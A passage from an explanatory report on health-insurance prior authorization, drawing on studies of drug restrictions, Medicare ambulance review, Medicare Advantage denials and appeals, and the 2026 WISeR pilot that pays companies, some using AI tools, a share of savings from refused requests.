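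The city's doctors also continued to receive real refusals from this plan and other insurers, which probably helped keep the sham review convincing. If a payer approved every request for years, doctors might stop believing that it was reviewing them.

UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, ended its review in 1999 and gave its doctors the final say on what care was necessary. California Healthline's *UnitedHealth* quotes a company doctor, Archelle Georgiou, explaining that the insurer had already been approving over 99 percent of requests. The New York trial supports the view that an insurer loses little by giving up the few refusals. But the trial kept its automatic approvals secret, while UnitedHealth told its doctors that review had ended, so it also gave up any deterrent effect of review.

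## Prior authorization and the cost of applying

Doctors in the New York trial had to apply for patients in both groups, so the trial could not show whether applying itself deters them. Research on prior authorization can show this, because one plan may require authorization for a drug that another covers without it. Researchers can then compare patients whose doctors must apply with patients whose doctors don't have to.

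### When a doctor applies

To get a restricted drug covered, the prescribing doctor fills in the insurer's form. The doctor usually has to explain why the patient needs this drug and what the patient has already tried, and attaches medical records as proof. If the doctor does not apply, the patient has to pay the full price, take something else or go without.

A doctor normally earns nothing when a pharmacy fills a prescription, so the fee that tempted the surgeon in the deterrence condition is missing here. That leaves the doctor's concern for the patient and the effort of applying, h. Let b be the patient's gain from the drug compared with the next best option, w the weight the doctor gives to that gain, and p the chance of approval. The doctor applies if

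p × w × b > h.

Suppose the insurer approves nearly every request, so p is about 1. The form takes $20 worth of the doctor's time, and the doctor values each dollar of benefit to the patient at ten cents. The doctor then applies only for patients who gain more than $200. If the drug costs the insurer $200 more than the alternative, the paperwork prevents exactly those prescriptions that are not worth their extra cost, even though the insurer refuses almost no requests.

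A second doctor has no assistant and a full waiting room, so the same form costs $60, and this doctor's patients get the drug only if they would gain more than $600. A patient who would gain $400 gets the drug from the first doctor but not from the second, even though the gain is twice the drug's extra cost. Paperwork filters out low-value care when patients vary a lot in how much they would benefit and doctors vary little in how much time they have, but when doctors vary more than patients, it mostly filters out the patients of busy doctors.

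Economists call a burden like this an ordeal. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) describes prior authorization as an "informative ordeal", because the form also gives the insurer information about the patient. A doctor who knows the criteria has little reason to apply for a patient who fails them, so prior authorization can filter requests better than it would through effort alone.

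### Drug plans assigned at random

Brot and colleagues studied Part D, Medicare's drug benefit, which private plans provide. Low-income members pay at most a few dollars for a covered drug, so price has little effect on their drug use. When a member's plan leaves the market or its premium rises above their premium subsidy, and they do not choose another plan, Medicare randomly assigns them one that the subsidy fully covers.

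These plans can have different rules for the same drug. In New York in 2009, members could be assigned to any of nine such plans. Four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restrictions, two required prior authorization, and three did not cover it. Using records from 2007 to 2015, the researchers compared members in the same region and year whom Medicare had assigned to plans with different rules for the same drug. About 91 percent enrolled in their assigned plan, and the researchers adjusted for those who did not.

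Prior authorization reduced the share of members who used a restricted drug by 26.9 percent. Days of treatment with the drug fell by 33.8 percent and spending on it by 21.9 percent.

Refusals probably explain little of this. Of every 100 members who would have used the drug if it needed no prior authorization, about 73 still got it when it did. Brot and colleagues had no records of requests, but from other studies they took 4 percent as a plausible refusal rate. At that rate, doctors would have made about 76 requests for these 100 members, and insurers would have refused three. The other 24 members would have had no request. Even at 15 percent, the highest refusal rate in the studies they consulted, about 14 of the 27 who went without the drug would have had no request. The form may have put off some of their doctors, and others may have expected a refusal.

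About half of the affected members took a related drug instead, and the rest took no drug in that class. Brot and colleagues suspect that many in the second group learned at the pharmacy that the drug needed approval and never went back to the doctor. The related drugs were much cheaper, so spending on them offset only 13.5 percent of the money saved on the restricted ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether the right patients lost their drugs. Use fell less among people already taking the drug and in classes where the researchers expected large benefits, such as heart drugs and antidepressants, but it fell more among older and non-white members. Switching to a related drug made up for 79 percent of the lost use among members with at least five chronic conditions, compared with 38 percent among those with none.

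### What the lost drugs were worth

Some critics want to abolish prior authorization. In *Ban Prior Authorization*, a brief from the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, Garden-Monheit and Freer (2026) call it a strategy to increase profits by denying necessary care. Brot and colleagues simulated a ban for the low-income members they studied. They estimated that it would raise annual drug spending by $96 per member (3.6 percent) and save about $10 in paperwork.

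The paperwork figure is based on other people's estimates. The researchers' preferred cost was $22.48 per request, with $18.53 borne by the doctor's office and the rest by the insurer. Members used an average of 0.299 restricted drugs a year. With 4 percent of requests refused, these numbers give about $7 per member a year. The published figure is $9.76, which matches the study's higher estimate of $31.30 per request. Either way, paperwork costs far less than the drugs.

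That result applies only to the drugs insurers chose to restrict, which tend to be expensive and to have few users. For a cheap, widely needed drug, doctors would have to fill in forms for many patients to prevent a few doubtful prescriptions. When Brot and colleagues simulated restrictions on every drug that plans covered without them, the extra paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved, and 91 percent of the patients who lost a drug took nothing in its place.

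A ban would also restore patients' access to drugs they value. The researchers estimated that value from what patients would pay. They could not learn this from people who pay almost nothing, so they studied 29,733 people who had recently qualified for the low-income subsidy. The average price these people paid per prescription fell by about $192, and the share filling a prescription for a given drug rose by 18 percent. The researchers used this response to draw a straight-line demand curve, which assumes that each extra dollar of price leads the same number of patients to forgo the drug.

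The value lost then depends on which patients go without the restricted drugs. Let T be the total amount patients would pay for these drugs, about $768 per member per year based on the published figures, and let s be the share of patients who lose them, 0.269.

| Patients who lose the drug | Value lost | Per member per year |
|---|---|---|
| Those who value it least | s²T | $56 |
| A random selection | sT | $207 |
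| Those who value it most | (1 − (1 − s)²)T | $358 |

Prior authorization saved $86 per member after paperwork costs. That is more than the value lost if it removes the least valued prescriptions, but less than half the value lost if it removes prescriptions at random, so it has to screen fairly well to be worthwhile. With a separate demand curve for each class of drugs, however, the loss from random screening is only about $70, and even poor screening would save more than it loses. Those estimates are very imprecise.

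A brand-name drug's price can be far above the cost of making it, so much of Medicare's saving is revenue that the manufacturer loses. If the drugs cost nothing to make, society would gain only by avoiding the burden of raising the tax money to buy them, which Brot and colleagues put at 30 to 50 cents per dollar. After subtracting paperwork costs, the gain would be $18 to $38, less than any of the losses in the table. An earlier abstract of *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* said the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid for the drugs, but the 2024 version leaves the question open.

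Patients may underestimate a drug's benefits, so what they would pay for it is also an imperfect guide to what it does for them. The researchers looked for direct effects on health by comparing members according to how many of their previous drugs the new plan restricted. Their central estimate was that restricting all of a member's drugs lowered deaths that year by 3 percent, but the data were compatible with effects ranging from a 20 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, so the study cannot show that the savings were harmless.

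### Drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder

Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, tried to separate the effect of the paperwork from that of the criteria. They studied drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid program in 2017 and 2018. Private plans managed the benefit, and some required prior authorization only at certain ages. UnitedHealth required it for children under 6, UPMC for patients over 18, and AmeriHealth and its affiliate Keystone First for patients over 21.

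Because a patient's need for a drug does not change abruptly at the age when a plan's paperwork requirements change, Alpert and Sun compared patients just below and just above each cutoff. They also checked for similar jumps in plans whose rules did not change at that age and found none.

Across the three cutoffs, prior authorization reduced the use of ADHD drugs by 14.7 percent and spending on them by 13.7 percent. The effects differed greatly by age.

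| Patients who needed approval | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | Down 7.7% (not statistically significant) | Down 16.2% |
| Over 18 | Down 10.6% | Down 10.0% |
| Over 21 | Down 29.4% | Down 29.8% |

The restrictions mainly changed which drug the youngest children took. UnitedHealth restricted Vyvanse, a popular brand-name drug, but left some cheaper drugs unrestricted. Doctors switched children to those, and the average price of a filled prescription fell by 23 percent. At 18 and 21, the plans restricted nearly all ADHD drugs, so patients had few alternatives and more went without. AmeriHealth's rule at 21 was also stricter than UPMC's at 18. AmeriHealth usually required proof that preferred drugs had failed, while UPMC let patients continue if they had started on stimulants before 18.

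Alpert and Sun then obtained the plans' approval criteria through a public records request. All the plans required an ADHD diagnosis, so the researchers counted patients as qualified if their records showed one or an algorithm predicted one from their other diagnoses and personal details. Use fell by 17.6 percent among patients who seemed to qualify and 24.2 percent among the rest.

Most of the people who lose treatment have a qualifying diagnosis, because most people who take ADHD drugs have one. Of 10,000 people enrolled, about 1,000 have a diagnosis, and 310 of them take an ADHD drug. Prior authorization causes about 56 of those 310 to stop. Of the 9,000 without a diagnosis, 54 take an ADHD drug, and prior authorization causes 13 of them to stop. People with a diagnosis therefore account for 56 of the 69 who stop, or 81 percent.

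Alpert and Sun attribute this 81 percent to the trouble of applying, since plans should have approved these patients. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because some plans also required a specialist's evaluation or a failed trial of another drug, so they could still refuse a patient with a diagnosis. When they used stricter definitions of a qualified patient, Alpert and Sun found a smaller effect, but it did not disappear. They estimate that qualified patients accounted for 69 to 81 percent of the savings.

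More importantly, the two reductions were similar. The filter stopped about a quarter of the unqualified patients and a sixth of the qualified ones, whereas a good filter would have stopped many unqualified patients and few qualified ones.

The study also supports the idea that busy doctors ration their effort. Use among restricted patients fell by 17.2 percent when the plan that covered most of a doctor's patients also had an age cutoff, and by 8.1 percent when it did not. Doctors with more forms to fill in apparently did not get better at it, or not enough to make up for the extra work. They did not prescribe less to patients in unrestricted plans, so there was no sign here of the spillover that some researchers suspected in hospital review.

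Alpert and Sun did not follow the patients' health or schoolwork, so they cannot say how the lost treatment affected them. The reduction in use lasted several months but gradually shrank, which suggests that some patients eventually got through the process.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Prior authorization has worked best in a case where many requests had never met the rules. People with kidney failure typically need dialysis three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if no other transport is safe, for instance because the patient cannot get out of bed. For years it paid ambulance companies first and seldom checked whether the rides qualified. Between 2003 and 2017 it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million nonemergency rides for dialysis patients, according to *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025).

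An ambulance company profits directly from the rides it proposes. At about $272 a ride before mileage, a patient who takes 20 one-way rides a month brings in more than $5,000. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring ambulance companies in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina to document a patient's need before providing repeated rides. If a company did not apply for prior authorization, Medicare reviewed its claims before paying them. The program expanded to five more states and the District of Columbia in 2016.

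*Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022) followed 1.7 million patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers from 2012 to 2019. Prior authorization reduced spending on nonemergency ambulance rides by 77 percent, or $1,136 per patient per year, relative to spending on similar patients in 13 other states. Total Medicare spending per patient fell by $1,530 a year, or 2.4 percent. The rides account for only three-quarters of that drop, so either prior authorization also reduced other care or the two groups of states differed in some way the study did not capture.

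Eliason and colleagues compared the program with criminal and civil cases. They found that payments for rides fell by 68 percent under prior authorization and by 19 percent after the first criminal case in a district, while civil suits had no detectable effect. A lawsuit requires finding the fraud and then recovering the money from a company that may not have it, whereas prior authorization stops the payment from being made.

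Many companies had depended on these rides. The number of suppliers in the first three states fell by 45 percent, according to the research firm Mathematica's official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model* (Asher, Contreary and colleagues, 2021). Claim denials rose at first but returned to their earlier level within two years, while the number of rides stayed low. By then, companies had apparently stopped proposing rides they could not justify.

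The effects on health were mostly reassuring. Contreary and colleagues found that unplanned hospital admissions fell slightly, and the Mathematica evaluation found no increase in deaths. But among patients with kidney failure, the share who needed emergency dialysis in a year rose by 1.44 percentage points from a baseline of 7.7 percent, or about one extra patient in 70. Scheduled dialysis also became slightly less common, so some patients may have missed sessions because they had no ride. Hospital admissions for complications of kidney failure fell, which suggests few of them came to serious harm.

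Medicare chose the first three states because they used these ambulances heavily, so the savings there were unusually large. In the states that joined in 2016, use fell by 64 percent, compared with 74 percent in the first three, and the saving per patient was less than a quarter as large. Medicare's actuary nevertheless certified in 2018 that a national program would save money, according to *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The national expansion was complete by August 2022.

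Ambulance companies apply for authorization under the ambulance program, while doctors apply under the ADHD restrictions. An ambulance company that gives up loses thousands of dollars, so it has good reason to apply for any patient who qualifies. A doctor who gives up on getting an ADHD drug approved loses nothing, and the patient bears the consequences. The ambulance rule was also narrow enough that medical records could usually show whether a patient met it.

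### Delay and staff time

Pharmacy records give the strongest evidence on delay. Alpert and Sun found that prior authorization added an average of 2.4 days between when a prescription was written and when it was filled. The share of prescriptions filled on the same day fell by 10 percentage points, and the share filled within a week fell by 8. These figures exclude patients who gave up and never got the drug.

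Surveys describe a heavier burden. Brot and colleagues and Alpert and Sun cite four of them.

| Survey | Run by | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical practices, 2009 | Casalino and colleagues, academic researchers | 20.4 hours of work per doctor per week on authorization requests, including staff time |
| Doctors, 2017 | American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby | 34% had at least one employee who did nothing else |
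| Drug requests, 2020 | CoverMyMeds, which sells software for making them | 83% began only after the patient had tried to fill the prescription |
| Patients, 2023 | KFF, a health policy research organization | About one in four people on Medicaid had faced a delay or denial |

The medical association opposes much prior authorization, and CoverMyMeds sells a remedy for it, so both had reasons to publicize the problem. The oldest survey also predates the spread of electronic requests. The Council for Affordable Quality Healthcare, an industry group, estimated that a manual request cost a doctor's office $18.53 in 2012 and $7.50 in 2015.

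In Mathematica's interviews and surveys about the ambulance program, mostly from 2015 and 2016, some dialysis staff described eligible patients whose treatment was late or missed while the ambulance company collected documents. Most suppliers said they had trouble getting those documents from doctors and treatment centers. The claims data, by contrast, showed no general decline in health. But an average over hundreds of thousands of patients can miss serious harm to a few, and the rise in emergency dialysis fits what the staff described.

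Alpert and Sun recommend making requests easier to start, for example with "gold-card" programs, which exempt doctors whose past requests the insurer has nearly always approved. Faster decisions would not help a patient whose doctor never applies. The American Medical Association has discussed billing insurers for the time its members spend on forms. Exempting doctors or paying them for this time would lower h and should bring back some qualified patients. The insurer would then have to rely more on the information in each request, because fewer doctors would screen out doubtful cases to avoid the work.

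## Reviewers who are paid to save money, and appeals against them

Some second-opinion programs barred consultants from operating on the patients they reviewed, so that nobody would confirm an operation in order to perform it. But a reviewer who is fully independent of the surgeon can still be biased toward refusal if the reviewer or the reviewer's employer keeps some of the money that a refusal saves. Patients may then lose care they need.

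### What a refusal is worth to the reviewer

A consultant on a fixed salary earns the same whether they approve or deny a procedure. This is the most neutral arrangement, but it gives the consultant no financial reason to study each case carefully, and the payer can still drop a consultant who approves too much. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service, has long used something similar. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) that it pays the regional contractors that process its claims for the cost of their reviews and gives them no share of the savings.

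An insurer's own nurses and doctors may earn salaries too, but their employer gains from refusals. More than half of Medicare's members now get their benefits from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. This incentive can affect decisions even if no reviewer earns a bonus, because the insurer chooses the criteria and trains the staff. The insurer also has reasons to limit refusals, since members can switch plans and Medicare rates each plan's quality.

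A contractor that receives a share of the savings has the opposite incentive to a surgeon who works for fees, because the contractor earns nothing if the patient has the operation.

There is little evidence comparing these reviewers on similar cases. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) comes closest. It covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Outside contractors were not uniformly stricter than insurers' own staff. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent. naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, handled half of all requests and denied 14 percent of them, while other contractors denied 9 percent. The inspector general suspected poor training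 and oversight of contractors, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of how reviewers were paid.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the most recent full count. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member. They fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 percent, up from 6.4 percent in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

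An insurer's denial rate is a poor measure of its strictness, because it depends on how many services need approval. UnitedHealth received one request per member and denied 12.8 percent of them. Elevance denied 4.2 percent but received three requests per member, so both insurers denied about 13 requests per 100 members, as did Humana. Centene, with many requests and a high denial rate, denied about 36.

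Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of requests for prior approval in fiscal year 2024, three times the Medicare Advantage rate, although its contractors had no share in the savings. It required approval for only a few services that it already had reason to suspect, such as repeated ambulance rides, so it received only about two requests per 100 members. Reviewing only doubtful services should produce a high denial rate even if the reviewers are neutral.

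The newest figures cover 2025, the first year for which a federal rule required insurers to publish their prior authorization rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers.

| Insurance, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
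| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans under the Affordable Care Act | 18% | 43% |

The rise in Medicare Advantage's denial rate from 7.7 to 12 percent overstates any real change. The 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, which insurers denied slightly less often. KFF also weighted it by membership, which gives more influence to insurers like UnitedHealth with many members but few requests per member.

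### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

If insurers reverse four-fifths of the denials that people appeal, it does not follow that four-fifths of all denials are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor with a strong case and complete records has more reason to appeal than one who knows the patient falls outside the rules. The same kind of selection raised the nonconfirmation rate in Cornell's voluntary plan.

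Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, v the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of the remaining denials that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one confirms a sound denial, the error rate among all denials is

av + (1 − a)u.

With the 2024 figures, av is 9.3 percent. Nobody can calculate u from the appeals data alone, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 98 percent, if all of them were.

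Even the 9.3 percent is uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the information available. The doctor may have supplied a missing document, or the insurer may have given in to avoid the next stage of appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that an independent reviewer hears the case at that stage, and that a loss there lowers the plan's quality rating.

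A random sample of denials avoids the selection problem. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) uses a sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. With 250 cases, the true share could easily be four percentage points higher or lower.

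The audit identified two common causes. Some insurers applied criteria that Medicare did not have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said the request lacked documentation, although the auditors found enough in the file.

The insurers' association, America's Health Insurance Plans, objected that the audit was misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The two figures are compatible, since if 5 percent of requests are denied and 13 percent of those denials are wrong, insurers wrongly deny about one request in 150. But insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018, and at that rate 195,000 of the denials would have been wrong. Appeals reversed only 86,193 denials that year, so even if every reversal corrected a wrong denial, more than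 100,000 wrong denials would have remained.

The audit tested whether care met Medicare's rules, not whether the patient needed it. Traditional Medicare pays for some care that meets the rules but does the patient little good. Still, 13 percent is a much better estimate of insurers' error rate than 81 percent. The two figures come from different years, but both could be accurate if only about 4 percent of unappealed denials were wrong.

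The inspector general's 2026 reports on care after a hospital stay show that the success rate of appeals can be misleading. The reports cover skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals, and long-term care hospitals (which treat patients with several serious conditions).

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
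| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Denials of nursing facility care were by far the most likely to be overturned on appeal, but insurers denied few requests for it. About two of every 100 nursing facility requests led to a denial that the insurer later reversed, compared with seven for rehabilitation hospitals and eight for long-term care hospitals. The initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many members had to pay a daily charge while they waited in the hospital.

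### The WISeR pilot

On January 1, 2026, Medicare began paying private companies a share of the money saved when they refuse care. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model applies to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out its terms.

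The pilot covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that already had published coverage rules and that it thought were prone to fraud or waste. It tried to leave out treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

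A doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the company for that state. The company may use AI to approve a request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor may also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and appeal if it doesn't pay. Doctors who skip the request face a review of the claim before payment, which can take weeks or months.

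CMS calculates the company's pay from refused requests that never lead to a paid claim. For each one, it takes the region's average payment for such claims over the previous year, deducts the share that Medicare's regular contractors would have refused anyway, and pays the company a percentage of the remainder. For example, if the average claim were $1,000 and the company's share were 10 percent (both invented figures), and the regular contractors used to refuse 3 percent, the company would earn $97 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

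Two provisions are meant to keep the company from refusing too many requests. If a doctor performs the service and wins an appeal over payment, CMS takes back what it paid the company for that case. CMS also pays the company less if it scores badly on quality, which CMS measures using audits of decisions, processing times, the results of resubmissions and appeals, and surveys of doctors and patients.

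Making the company give back the money is a weak deterrent on its own. The deterrence condition for surgeons also applies to the company if g is its gain from refusing a valid request, q is the chance that the doctor gets the refusal overturned, and L is any further loss to the company when that happens. If the company only gives back its $97, L is zero, and a company that cared only about income would gain from refusing valid requests as long as some doctors gave up. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 9.3 percent of denials on appeal. With q at that level, L would have to be about $950 to remove the incentive.

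That probably exaggerates the problem, because doctors contest refusals of valid requests more often than other refusals, and resubmitting is easier than appealing. If doctors got half of the wrong refusals overturned, a penalty of $97 would be enough. The quality adjustment has to supply this penalty. Its audits are especially important because they can detect wrong refusals that nobody contested, as the inspector general's audit did. A company also profits when a doctor drops a valid request because resubmitting is too much trouble, so it has little financial reason to make the process easy unless the surveys and processing times affect its pay enough.

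### The agency's case for the pilot

CMS argued that fee-for-service payment rewards doctors for providing more care, and cited an estimate that waste makes up 25 percent of American health spending. It also quoted a much smaller figure for the kind of care at issue, from Medicare's payment advisory commission, which estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Medicare as a whole spent $1.03 trillion in 2023.

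The agency had better evidence that prior authorization reduces the use of selected services. Besides the ambulance program, it cited five outpatient treatments that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery. Medicare spent $51 million on them in the last six months of 2019, before it required approval, and $35 million in the same months of 2023. This before-and-after comparison spans the pandemic. CMS also cited a study in which Medicare Advantage members received 9.2 percent fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare. CMS thought the difference was probably due in large part to tighter review.

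In a 2025 survey of private health insurers in 16 states, 92 percent already used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts reported that an automated tool could process 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures immediately. In another trial, a model predicted with high accuracy whether a group of doctors would recommend surgery for narrowing of the lower spine. CMS itself described the evidence on such tools as "nascent". Faster decisions help patients whose requests the software approves, but a model that matches a panel of doctors' recommendations will also reproduce their mistakes.

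AI could also extend review to more services by making it cheaper. CMS wanted each service in the pilot to cost more than its review, and more services will meet that condition if AI lowers the cost of reviewing them.

The pilot may save little at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes made up the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that rising prices drove most of the growth. Prior authorization doesn't affect prices. Medicare separately changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026, and expected the change to cut its spending on them by nearly 90 percent that year.

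### Letters, delays and complaints

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. In September, Cohen wrote for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) that about 1,000 pages of the records showed widespread delays and denials and contained reports of harm to patients. The letters released in October are more specific. Hanson describes how CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March.

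- CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The company was supposed to decide within three.
- Zyter had not sent any decision letters to patients or doctors in Arizona, according to a letter of February 27.
- Doctors in Washington had complained about Virtix Health, and CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following its guidance.
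- Innovaccer's online portal in Ohio was due on January 5. CMS extended the deadline to February 5, but the portal was still not working by then. In a notice of February 20, CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment if the company missed its deadlines.

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical decisions. Most of these failures look like the result of a rushed launch, and only the letter to Virtix raises the possibility of excessive refusals. The letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care. The threat to withhold payment still mattered, because a company that faces no penalty for a backlog has little reason to hire enough staff.

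Hospitals described longer waits than the companies' deadlines allowed. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell published the results. The hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks, and that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they are not neutral, and 16 hospitals in one state may not represent the rest of the pilot. But their account is consistent with the backlogs that CMS itself recorded elsewhere.

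### The first evaluation

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in JAMA on October 26, 2026. The researchers used a database of electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with those in the rest of the country, over the two years before the pilot and its first six months (University of Minnesota, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*).

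Use of epidural steroid injections, the most common service in the pilot, fell by 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that doctors in these states were becoming more cautious about everything.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the unadjusted changes from the study. The last column below compares the two groups of states.

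| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | Down 7% | Up 14% | 18% lower |
| Other targeted services | Down 22% | Down 4% | 19% lower |
| Planned but left out | Down 2% | Up 5% | 7% lower |

Most of the estimated effect on injections comes from growth in the other states, so the estimate depends on the assumption that injections would have grown equally fast in the pilot states without the pilot. The 7 percent gap for the services that CMS left out may be due to chance. If it is real, something other than the pilot also lowered use in the six states, and the pilot's own effect is smaller than it appears.

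The reduction in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, while the reduction in the other services shrank from 21 to 18 percent. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett, who is also a physician, suggested that doctors may be adapting rapidly and wondered whether the extra work is justified if it hardly changes who gets care. The backlogs could also explain the smaller reduction in injections, because a patient whose request sat unanswered in February would count toward the first quarter's reduction but might have had the injection in the second.

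The study did not test whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. Neprash called this the key question the researchers could not yet answer. The results also cannot show the effect of paying companies a share of the savings, because every company in the pilot is paid that way. Testing that effect would require some states where reviewers apply the same rules for a fixed fee. If refusals rose only where companies shared the savings, an audit of randomly chosen cases could show whether the additional refusals were mistakes.

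The pilot was still running in early December 2026, but its funding was in doubt. In June, the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot. In July, the Senate, which Republicans also controlled, voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote fell along party lines. The House bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed in its place expires on December 11.

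### Checks on the reviewer

External appeal takes the final decision away from the party that saves money by denying care. In Medicare Advantage, when an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic step. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully, and that this may help explain why they reverse more of their denials. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign that the check works, though it protects only patients who appeal.

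Doctors can more easily tell which denials to contest when the review criteria are published. Many earlier review firms kept theirs as trade secrets. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where those criteria are complete. This addresses one of the two causes of error in the 2022 audit, but not the other, which was reviewers overlooking documents already in the file. The reporting rule that took effect in 2026 adds some public scrutiny, but it does not require insurers to give the number of requests or break down their denials by service. CMS has begun a trial of more detailed reporting, which it expects to require of all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

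Some states have also restricted automated denials. USC Schaeffer Center researchers describe AI software in the WISeR pilot that flags requests as unnecessary or harmful. *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) reports that three of the pilot states, Arizona, Texas and Washington, do not allow insurers to use AI alone to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. The pilot's own rule that a clinician must review each refusal has much the same aim.

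A clinician who reviews denials can catch errors that software misses, and gives patients someone to hold responsible. But insurers' clinical staff were already reviewing requests when the inspector general found that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A clinician who works for the insurer or a contractor may share the employer's interest in refusing requests, and one who has only a few minutes for each case may accept whatever the software recommends. Laws that require a clinician to approve denials are likely to protect patients better if regulators also check a random sample of the denials that clinicians approve.

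## What review programs cost and saved

A payer saves money only if the procedures that patients go without would have cost more than the review and the care they receive instead, combined. Fewer steroid injections under the WISeR pilot therefore do not necessarily mean that Medicare saved money. People who ran second-opinion programs reported saving several dollars for each dollar spent, and in 1986 the federal government proposed requiring them in every state's Medicaid plan.

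### The balance for one reviewed case

Let d be the fall in the chance of the procedure that results from the review, S the cost of the procedure, and A the cost of the alternative care. Let c be the cost of the review and e the value of the time that doctors and patients spend on it. The net saving per reviewed case is

d(S − A) − c − e.

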